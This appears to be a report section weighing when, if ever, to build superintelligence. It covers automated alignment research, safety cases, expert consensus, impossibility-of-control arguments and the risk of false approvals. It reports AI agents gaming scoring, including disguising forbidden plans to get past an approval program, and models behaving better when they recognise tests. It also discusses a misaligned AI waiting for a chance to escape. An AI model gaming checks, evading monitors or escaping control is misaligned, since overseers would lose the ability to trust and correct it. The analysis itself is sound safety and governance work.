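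There is also a limit to what researchers can learn from today's models. Bowkis and colleagues note that current systems' misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A method that works on them might fail on a system that does neither. Research on existing models could therefore progress quickly at first, then slow down once researchers had learned what they could from them.

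### Pausing early or pausing late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks the best time for safety research is after developers have built the dangerous system and before they release it. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker models and guess the real system's design, so he expects moderate progress. Once the system exists, they can run it in a confined setting, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use its own abilities to speed up the work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

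In his model the windfall is temporary. Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about a year, then returns to its earlier rate for several years, and after that stays very slow. For many of the starting risks and rates of progress he tries, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In some cases he would even hurry through the period before it exists to reach the windfall sooner.

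Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, partly because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments also have to control who runs it, which requires more intrusive inspection than controlling who trains new ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers could safely rely on early AGI to solve the alignment problem. They think it may be too weak to do so quickly, while anything stronger is more dangerous to create. The early systems would also have to be either already aligned or safely controlled despite being misaligned, and they consider both unlikely.

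The model from the last section allows a rough comparison of early and late pauses. Suppose the build risk starts at 30% and people want it down to 10% before they go ahead. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, an early pause takes 22 years, and a background risk of 0.2% a year gives a 4.3% chance of losing everything during that time. Now suppose researchers could do the same work in one year with the finished system in front of them. The late pause is then better only if the chance of losing control of the system during that year is below about 4%.

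Bostrom's plan therefore depends on developers being able to safely hold a system that they don't yet know how to control. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents, is evidence that they can't. Companies would also have to resist the pressure, which Aguirre describes, to use a system once they have built it. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

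Even if the windfall is real, an early pause wouldn't forfeit it, because later generations who decided to build would have their own finished system to study. They would also start with whatever they had learned from theory and weaker models. Bostrom's argument shows that the years before the system exists may be much less productive than the years just after, which should lower estimates of how much people would learn during a long early pause.

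### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI could raise k without anybody building superintelligence, if existing models can do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August. They chose ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak". For each failure, they picked a small open model with roughly two to seven billion adjustable numbers and assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to retrain it.

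Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests by measuring how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. Any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions was disqualified.

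For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the original model on an extra test the agents weren't told about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. They cost about $4 an hour, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

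This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't see how their ideas scored and then improve them, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. The agents reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it had disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the program that approved its work. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

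A smaller trial is closer to what people would need for superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for the idea that each generation of AI can help align the next. But the capability gap was small, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

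None of this shows that AI can align a superintelligence. The agents succeeded because people had already identified the failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues concede that an agent has nothing to improve against when a failure is new or too rare to measure. Some failures may also appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. They worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

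An earlier Anthropic experiment, from April, shows how a good score can mislead. Claude agents had to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. By Anthropic's account, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the student's full ability in seven days. In five more days, the agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder, the gains then vanished in production. Anthropic's technical post says the main difficulty is now designing measures on which agents can improve without exploiting the test.

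Agents also do much worse when they have to carry out a whole scientific project. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tests whether they can rediscover known results from start to finish, using 40 tasks in ten sciences. In June the best agent averaged only 21.5, and *ResearchClawBench* called such systems "far from reliable". More recent models may do better.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment may stay hard to automate. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify an answer, from fuzzy ones, where even experts may disagree about the answer. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but judging what the result implies about a future superintelligence is fuzzy, and people are often bad at it. An AI trained to win human approval will make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Its research could look convincing but be wrong, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage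 it.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) similarly divides the work into running experiments, conceptual work on what alignment requires and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI will soon take over much of the experimental work. The conceptual work is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress, but he thinks the alignment problem would be more or less solved if AI could do it well. The August agents did hardly any conceptual work, since Chen and colleagues had decided what to measure.

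A ban passed now would leave these agents in existence. By MIRI's figures, half an hour of training on a similar chip uses roughly a five-thousandth of the computation at which its monitoring would begin, so later researchers could run thousands of such trials without permission. But Cotton-Barratt points out that an AI that can do alignment experiments has nearly all the skills needed to make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control the running of any AI that could substantially automate AI development. Such an AI may be close. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Inspectors would then have to check what the agents were researching as well as how much computing power they used, and alignment research can look very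 similar to research that makes AI more capable.

### Making people more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a ban on superintelligence can last forever, because somebody will eventually find a cheap way to build it or get round the rules. The best plan they can think of is to use the time a ban provides to make some people much more intelligent through biotechnology. Scientists normally learn by trial and error, which doesn't work if the first error is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares want people so clever that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it really would. Such people might get superintelligence right on the first try.

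They say some of the technology is starting to become available, but give no date for the rest. If the method works on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about 25 years from the first success to grow up and train. People would reasonably want to see whether the first children were healthy before having many more. A treatment for adults could be much quicker, if anybody found one. An AI ban wouldn't forbid this research, and MIRI's version would still allow specialised AI tools for biology. However, many countries have laws against altering the genes of future children.

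Whether the plan is worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous the wait is. Suppose that ordinary research does nothing to reduce the build risk for 40 years, and that enhanced researchers then cut it by 10% a year. If the build risk starts at 30% and the background risk is 0.2% a year, waiting 67 years in all gives the best chance of success, 86%, compared with 70% for building at once. If the background risk is 1% a year, building at once is better unless the enhanced researchers can start within about 14 years, and the first enhanced children would still be at school then.

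The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that someone who thinks even capable AI helpers couldn't solve alignment needs to explain why enhanced humans could. Part of the answer is that enhanced humans might be easier to trust, because they may already have human values. An AI helper is safe only if its makers have managed to give it acceptable goals, which is part of the problem it is supposed to solve.

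This is a good answer for people who think AI helpers would be capable enough but might betray us. It doesn't help if the problem is too hard, since thousands of AI researchers working day and night might then fail just as a few hundred geniuses would. Yudkowsky and Soares must also believe that intelligence brings good judgement, particularly about one's own mistakes. Very clever people have often been overconfident, and nobody has met anyone as clever as the people in this plan. Some of them might also prefer to use their talents to build superintelligence sooner.

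### Leaving the other problems to superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence soon would instead solve alignment now and leave all other problems, from disease to the risk of war, to the aligned superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept leaving some problems to it but argue that others can't wait.

People may use weaker AI to develop a new weapon before any superintelligence can defend against it. Other problems can be solved only for a while, or depend on precedents that early decisions set. Some institutions take years to change, so governments have to start reforming them before the reforms are needed. People may also agree to share power more easily while nobody knows who will end up with it, and the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

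Alignment is the one problem that nobody can safely leave to a superintelligence, because people would have to solve it before they could trust the answer. Leaving it to later humans avoids this circularity, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's tests apply to that choice too, and people who defer would still have a lot to do themselves. If enhanced researchers are to be ready in forty years, somebody has to start the biological research now. Governments that want to decide together who will control superintelligence should negotiate before one of them is clearly ahead.

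MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason to want more time even if AI can do the technical research quickly. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human deliberation and government timetables speed up far less. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been given only 24 hours to decide. Even if a technical solution arrived in a week, people would have no more time to deliberate.

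If people built an aligned superintelligence, they might be unprepared to decide whether to hand it control of the future. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, described a growing argument over this question at the end of 2026. Like many others in the dispute, he opposes handing over control. But he expects strong pressure to do so once such a system exists, because the known alternatives would then look worse, and he thinks it close to insane to keep trying to build one without a plan. Deferral would give people time to make that plan, even if they learned nothing more about control.

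### Whether later people would be wiser

Later generations could understand control better and still use the knowledge badly. Some advocates of waiting hope that later generations would also have better values, and recent history gives some support for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the uptake of universal human rights, decolonisation and the movement for animal rights among the new ideas of the past century. If values kept changing in this direction, later generations might take more care over risks to those who have no say in the decision.

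The same list includes the spread of fascism and of Maoism. Somebody in 1910 who left a dangerous decision to the leaders of 1940 would have left it partly to Hitler and Stalin. So even if values do improve in the long term, the people in power when the decision comes up may not have better values. It is also hard to say how much values have improved, because people measure the improvement by the values they have now. A generation with quite different values would probably see history as progress towards its own.

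Value drift is the gradual change in what people care about from one generation to the next. It might lead later people to worry less about extinction, or to see nothing wrong in machines replacing humans, and they could then lift a ban for reasons its founders would have found appalling. The later people wouldn't necessarily be mistaken, since they might have thought harder about the question and have better arguments. The change would be more worrying if it came from propaganda, or from growing up with advice from AI systems that told people what they wanted to hear. Today's models could have this effect during a ban if people kept using them.

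If a ban succeeded, later generations would lack the experience that led people to support it. The officials who first enforce it will remember the Hugging Face incident and know why they wrote each rule. Their successors will have only the rules and the records, and after fifty years without an incident, some may think the danger was exaggerated. Others may defend every rule without knowing which ones matter. Governments could reduce this loss by preserving old models and the experiments in which they misbehaved, so that each new generation of researchers could rerun the experiments and see the failures firsthand.

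Later decision-makers might have less financial incentive to judge superintelligence safe. Today, many of the people best placed to judge its safety own shares in the companies that want to build it. If a ban lasted long enough, those companies would have closed or moved into other businesses, and experts could assess the risk with less money at stake. This would be most useful early in the discussion of whether to lift the ban, because investors would return as soon as they expected it to end. A government that feared its rivals would still be under as much pressure to build superintelligence as before.

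How much this matters depends on how long the wait is. After fifteen years, people would have much the same values and a clear memory of why they had stopped. They would rely mainly on what they had learned from existing models and AI researchers. A wait of several generations would allow far more time for progress in theory and human enhancement, but the founders would have to trust later generations, whose values they couldn't predict, to keep paying for the research.

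## How anyone could tell that control methods are adequate

Premise 4 is that later people will be able to tell when they know enough. This raises three separate questions: whether control methods are adequate, whether people judge them adequate, and whether people have good grounds for that judgement. A committee could toss a coin and happen to approve methods that work, or carefully weigh excellent evidence and still approve methods that fail.

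Under the rule this report considers, later generations may build superintelligent AI once they judge that they can control it, whether or not they are right. The people who start the wait presumably want their successors to build it only if control would really work. But successors couldn't follow that as a separate instruction, because any generation that judged its methods adequate would also believe it was obeying the instruction. A more useful rule would specify the evidence people must have before their judgement counts.

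A false approval is a judgement that control methods are adequate when they are not. The share of approvals that are false depends on how accurate the reviewers are and on how many of the methods they review are adequate. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of adequate methods and 5% of inadequate ones. Then 6% of their approvals are false if half the methods they review are adequate, but 54% are false if only one in twenty is. Someone who thinks control is very difficult should therefore demand a much stricter review than someone who thinks it is fairly easy.

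### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre wants developers to guarantee that their systems will stay within limits. He means that they should state a probability of failure and give a reason to believe it, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already have to.

A long record of trials without a failure could be one reason to think that control methods are adequate. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n such trials, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is very low therefore takes a very large number of trials. Aircraft designers aim for catastrophic failures of a system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take a single aircraft some 340,000 years of flying. Designers instead measure how often each part fails, add backups, and calculate how often everything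 would fail together.

Superintelligence could be worth attempting even if the risk were far higher than one in a billion. In the main example of the stopping rule, people should go ahead at a build risk of 3.8%. But to show by trials alone that the risk is below 4%, they would need about 75 attempts at superintelligence without a failure, and even one failure would be unacceptable.

Calculating the figure from the parts doesn't work either, because a trained model has no parts with known failure rates. Developers can run many trials on weaker models, but these can miss important problems. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once people use the system. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The Indian Express'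 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set levels at which it would block further progress. People testing a superintelligence would have to assume that it could recognise almost any test.

One of many estimates of the risk comes from Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI causes human extinction at around 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The article adds that nobody can test such predictions. Irving's estimate doesn't meet Aguirre's standard, because the only reason to believe it is that Irving does. An estimate like this may still be a sensible summary of what an expert believes, and people have to base their decisions on something.

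### Formal proof

Mathematical proof would be a much better reason, though so far it works only for short programs and simple properties.

The best-known success is a proof that the core of an operating system did what its specification required, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* in 2009. The program was about 8,700 lines long, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware behaved as described. In 2018 researchers announced that many common processors could leak supposedly protected data, a flaw that a proof relying on that assumption would not have revealed.

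AI could greatly reduce the effort this work takes. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people could use a proof written by an AI they didn't trust, if they had stated the theorem themselves and trusted the checking program. Aguirre expects AI tools to extend proofs to much more complex programs, including the "wrappers" that surround an AI system and restrict what it can do, and perhaps to AI itself.

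To prove that an AI system is safe, people would first need to state the right theorem, and nobody knows how. Engineers can precisely specify a property such as "the chips stop when the operator presses this button." But proving it would not rule out that the system could talk the operator out of pressing the button, or had already copied itself to other chips. "The system does not harm people" would cover those cases, but no one can express it as a statement about billions of numbers in a neural network. As of 2026, nobody has proved anything of this kind about the goals of an advanced general-purpose model. With superintelligence, people might be able to prove that some of the equipment around the system is secure long before they can prove whether the system itself is safe.

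### Safety cases

A safety case can combine proofs, tests and ordinary reasoning. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines it as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. Whoever writes a safety case starts from a claim, such as "this system will not escape", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can see which claim is weakest.

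*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even when it could, or that other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, judge it safe.

So far developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. When the UK's AI Security Institute began work on safety cases, it explained that capability tests were sufficient evidence because models then lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control. This argument can't be used for superintelligence, which by definition has those abilities. Outside controls would have to hold against a system that can outthink the people who designed them, and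 using other AI systems to help would require showing that those systems are trustworthy. The safety case would therefore depend mostly on the trustworthiness of the superintelligence itself, for which there is the least evidence. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper by researchers from several institutions, drafts a case that a model isn't scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate, but says the draft lacks details crucial to a strong case.

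Developers have since begun to adopt the idea. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. The company describes turning these documents into full safety cases as an aspiration. New and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

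Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training AI. A written safety case for each training run has to cover how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model while training continues. Someone from a different team then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

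The dissent report is a good idea, because people who are told to build an argument for safety tend to find one. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this as an objection to safety cases in general. But under OpenAI's procedure, the person who writes the dissent report and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

In November OpenAI brought in four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training has encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four but points out that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for those findings.

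None of this was designed to license superintelligence. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the release or use of models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases but couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on keeping models in restricted computing environments. That is reasonable if the restrictions can contain the model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September proposal would be enough even if OpenAI carried it out in full, although he thought it would be a vast improvement.

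The form of a safety case also doesn't guarantee its quality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds significant limitations in the alignment field's safety cases when comparing them with the older practice in safety-critical industries. Those industries developed their methods after decades of accidents and near misses, and they know roughly what a complete list of dangers looks like. A safety case for superintelligence could address every danger on its list and still fail because of one that nobody thought to include.

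### Agreement among experts

If no single document can settle the question, people could ask whether the experts who have read all of them agree. The Statement on Superintelligence makes broad scientific consensus part of its condition for lifting the prohibition it calls for. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly proposes keeping a halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that work could resume without a risk of catastrophe.

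As of 2026, experts do not agree that control methods are adequate. Some of the best-informed people expect disaster, while others in the same companies are trying to build superintelligent AI. For agreement to be good evidence, the experts would have to reach it independently, have little to gain from either answer, and have a record of being right about similar questions. Nobody could have a record of being right about superintelligence before it existed, but researchers could build a record on related questions by predicting how new and stronger models will behave. If those predictions kept failing, people would have good reason not to trust the researchers' judgment about superintelligence.

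Experts may also agree mainly because researchers who think a line of work is hopeless or dangerous tend to leave it. And a consensus can be wrong, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists agreed that the aether existed. "Justified" is therefore the important word in MIRI's phrase, because judging whether a consensus is justified means examining the evidence that the experts are relying on.

### The test that can't be repeated

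The same gap in the evidence is a problem for all four standards. The first full test of a control method comes when people use it on a system that could defeat it. A weak system may obey because it shares its makers' goals or because it has no way to win, and its behaviour can look the same in both cases. Observers can tell which explanation is right only when the system is strong enough to win. If the methods fail then, the people who would have learned from the failure will be dead or unable to act on what they learned. Those who argue this way conclude that the methods have to work the first time, before anyone has seen them work under the same conditions.

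An obvious reply is that developers build a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can check at every stage whether their methods still work, while failures are still survivable. Researchers can also stage a fake chance to escape that looks real to the model and see whether the model takes it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes an example of the step-by-step approach. In August 2026, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it collected evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

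The main dispute is over how much evidence from weaker AI systems can show about controlling superintelligence. The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996 shows how such evidence can mislead. The rocket reused guidance software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. It picked up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4 had, which produced a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch. The earlier flights were evidence that the software worked, but only at speeds within Ariane 4's range. The engineers were able to fix the fault and eventually had a reliable launcher, but people might not get a second attempt after failing to control a superintelligence.

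People who are optimistic about weaker systems can answer that Ariane's engineers only needed to test carefully at the new speeds, since later simulations on the ground reproduced the fault. The equivalent for AI would be to test a system under conditions that match its real opportunities. This gets harder as the system becomes more capable, because a more capable system is harder to fool with an imitation of the world. Unlike the rocket, an AI with bad goals may also wait to act on them until it can tell that it would succeed, which is a reason to expect its behaviour to change at the decisive step.

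Fixing the failures developers can see may make it harder to tell whether control methods are adequate. If developers retrain a model each time they catch it deceiving them, they may remove the deception or leave only the kinds they can't catch, and the test results would look equally clean in both cases. Both defenders and skeptics of such testing can cite OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), because the company's existing tests had missed new kinds of failure, and it then used those failures to build better tests.

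David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, thinks that fixing problems as they appear is bound to fail once AI systems act on their own. According to The News International, he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with backup systems that catch human errors, and to develop a new science of controlling autonomous systems.

Understanding why a control method works matters more than the number of tests it has passed. Engineers trust a bridge longer than any built before because they have a theory of how loads and materials behave, and they have tested that theory in thousands of other structures. Researchers could similarly learn a lot about stronger models from weaker ones if they understood why a control method works and could predict which changes in a system would break it. Researchers who know only that a method has worked so far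 are in the position of the engineers who reused Ariane 4 software in Ariane 5, where it failed. In 2026, most of the evidence for alignment methods is a record of past success without a theory to explain it. A long wait would help with this only if it produced theory as well as more test results.

### Arguments that control is impossible

Some computer scientists think no evidence could show that control methods are adequate, because controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), based their argument on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever. If a checker that could do this existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.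 The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a containment program that examines an AI before it runs and blocks it if it would harm people. To be certain of catching every harmful program, it would have to work as follows:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any ordinary program T, and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. (Assume that T is harmless by itself.)
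3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. The checker could therefore be used to tell whether any program finishes.
5. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to a checker that has to be right about every program, which nobody needs. It is easy to prove that a program that prints one word and stops will finish, even though no method works for all programs. A regulator could require developers to design their systems so that someone can check them, and accept only those that come with a proof. This has the drawback of rejecting some harmless systems whose safety no one could prove, but the regulator wouldn't have to decide every case. Engineers can also make some properties true by construction. If a timer cuts a computer's power after an hour, the computer will stop then, whatever program it is running.

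The result still matters for the systems companies build. Nobody designed today's large models to be checked. A general-purpose system can also write and run new programs, so anyone who wants a proof about its behaviour has to restrict which programs it may run. Removing every restriction to get the most from a superintelligence would leave people unable to prove much about it. Turing's theorem therefore supports a trade-off between how freely a system can act and how much people can prove about it, but not the stronger claim that control is impossible.

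In a 2022 paper on whether AI is controllable, Roman Yampolskiy makes the broader case that complete control is out of reach, because it depends on prediction, understanding and verification, which all have limits. He argues that people can't predict every action of an agent smarter than they are, because then they could work out the same actions themselves. They can't fully understand its reasons, since any explanation simple enough for them would leave something out. They can't completely verify it either, because whatever they use to check it also needs checking, and so on without end. He also describes a paradox in which a perfectly obedient AI is ordered to disobey and can't comply, since obeying the order would mean disobeying it.

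The paradox shows only that nothing can carry out an order that contradicts itself. The point about prediction is more serious but proves less than it seems. A person who always loses to a chess program can't predict its moves, but can be sure they will all be legal, because separate software enforces the rules. To control a superintelligence, people would need to predict that it will stay within certain limits, and they might manage this without predicting what it does within them. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can set limits that a superintelligence couldn't get around, and the chess example doesn't settle that. The regress of checkers applies to every machine ever built, and in practice people stop checking when the remaining doubt is small enough.

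Yampolskiy accepts that this doesn't rule out solutions that only probably work. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt reports in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that Yampolskiy thinks safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution only has to be good enough. Hunt replies that an imperfect solution isn't good enough against a superintelligence, which would find and use any flaw, however small.

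Hunt is right about a system that is trying to escape. Engineers can accept a bolt with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking, but a one-in-a-million weakness in a lock gives little protection against someone who can try every weakness until one works. A system with the right goals, though, isn't looking for weaknesses. If people could be 97% sure of its goals, the build risk might be about 3% even with imperfect locks, which the stopping rule could allow. The impossibility arguments rule out certainty and a checker that works for everything, but they don't rule out a 3% risk. Still, nothing in the replies shows that people will ever get the risk that low.

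If superintelligent AI cannot be controlled, a rule that permits building it once people can control it amounts to a permanent ban only if reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers would keep examining new methods, all of them inadequate, and any approval they gave would be mistaken. The rule's only effect would then be to give each generation another chance to approve an inadequate method.

OpenAI made a promise with the same structure in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.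 How well this protects people depends on how reliable the demonstrations are. OpenAI also warned that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. If so, evidence about a system's goals isn't enough, and reviewers would need to know that people could still overrule it.

### False approval over many generations

Even careful reviewers are likely to approve inadequate control methods eventually if they review them enough times. Suppose that the methods stay inadequate and that each generation has a 5% chance of wrongly approving them. The chance that at least one of ten generations approves them and builds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. After 14 generations, it is more than half. At one review per 25-year generation, that takes 350 years, so the problem matters far more for a wait of centuries than for one of fifteen years. More frequent reviews would make it matter sooner.

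A constant 5% is a simplification. Reviewers will probably find it easy to reject methods that are obviously poor, and are most likely to be fooled by methods that are nearly good enough. Progress that makes a safety case more persuasive without making the system safe could raise the chance of false approval.

One remedy is to require two successive generations to approve before anybody builds. If each generation has a 5% chance of wrongly approving, and their errors are independent, the chance that a given pair both wrongly approve is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Ten generations contain nine such pairs, so the chance that this happens at least once is at most 2.25%, and works out to about 2.1%.

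But the errors may well be correlated. The second generation would learn the subject from textbooks written by the first, use many of the same tests, and perhaps rely on AI helpers descended from the same models. An important danger missing from the first safety case could easily be missing from the next. Knowing that others had already approved might make the second reviewers less careful, and companies would have spent 25 years preparing for approval. The table gives the chance that people build superintelligent AI on the basis of a false approval within ten generations, with the average error rate kept at 5%.

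| How the errors are related | One approval is enough | Two successive approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 2.1% |
| After one false approval, the next generation has a 50% chance of another | 25% | 12% |
| Either every generation approves falsely or none does | 5% | 5% |

If the errors are completely shared, a second approval adds nothing to the first. For the second judgement to be useful, the earlier generation would need to pass on its raw evidence and dissent reports as well as its conclusions, and the later generation should start from different methods where it can.

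Waiting another 25 years for a second approval also carries a 4.9% chance of losing everything, if the background risk is 0.2% a year. In the example where half of all methods are adequate, an independent second approval cuts the chance that an approved method is inadequate from 6% to 0.4%, which barely makes up for the risk of waiting. Where only one in twenty is adequate, it cuts the chance from 54% to 7%, which far outweighs that risk. Requiring approval from two generations is therefore a sensible precaution for people who think control is very hard, but its value is doubtful for everyone else.

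*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a closely related problem, in which several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each makes an imperfect estimate of whether it would do good. If any one of them can act alone, the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them takes a harmful action. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of false approval in a given year, the chance of at least one false approval that year would be about 40%, the same as for ten generations over 250 years.

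Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic of the group, or defer to what the group would decide. Generations can do only some of this, because they can't hold a vote with the dead or the unborn. But a later generation knows that the earlier ones refused, and it can read why. If it has new evidence of the kind they said was missing, their refusals give it little reason to hesitate. If it has much the same evidence and is simply more hopeful, their refusals are a warning that it may be the generation that happens to get it wrong.

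Giving everyone a veto would remove this curse but create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would then decide. If ten independent reviewers each approve adequate methods 80% of the time and all ten have to agree, the group will approve adequate methods only about 11% of the time.

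## What waiting costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths and nothing else could, each year of waiting would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. People who reject premise 5, that waiting does less harm than the risk it avoids, often have these deaths in mind.

Whether the premise is true depends on whose lives count. On an impersonal view, all lives count, including those of people who may never exist. Extinction is then terrible mainly because of everyone who would have lived afterwards, and the deaths during a delay hardly matter by comparison. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad because of how it affects particular people, usually those alive now, so the deaths during a delay can decide the question.

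### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion possible people from ever living.

He then argues that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. Take one billion as a low figure, and suppose that each year of a settled future is worth the same. One extra percentage point of chance of reaching that future is worth a hundredth of it, and a hundredth of a billion years is ten million years. The exact figure is a little higher if success is uncertain. Someone who could raise the chance of success from 70% to 71% by waiting d years would break even when

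0.71 × (1,000,000,000 − d) = 0.70 × 1,000,000,000

which makes d about 14 million years. By the same arithmetic, a thirty-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the overall risk by only three millionths of a percentage point.

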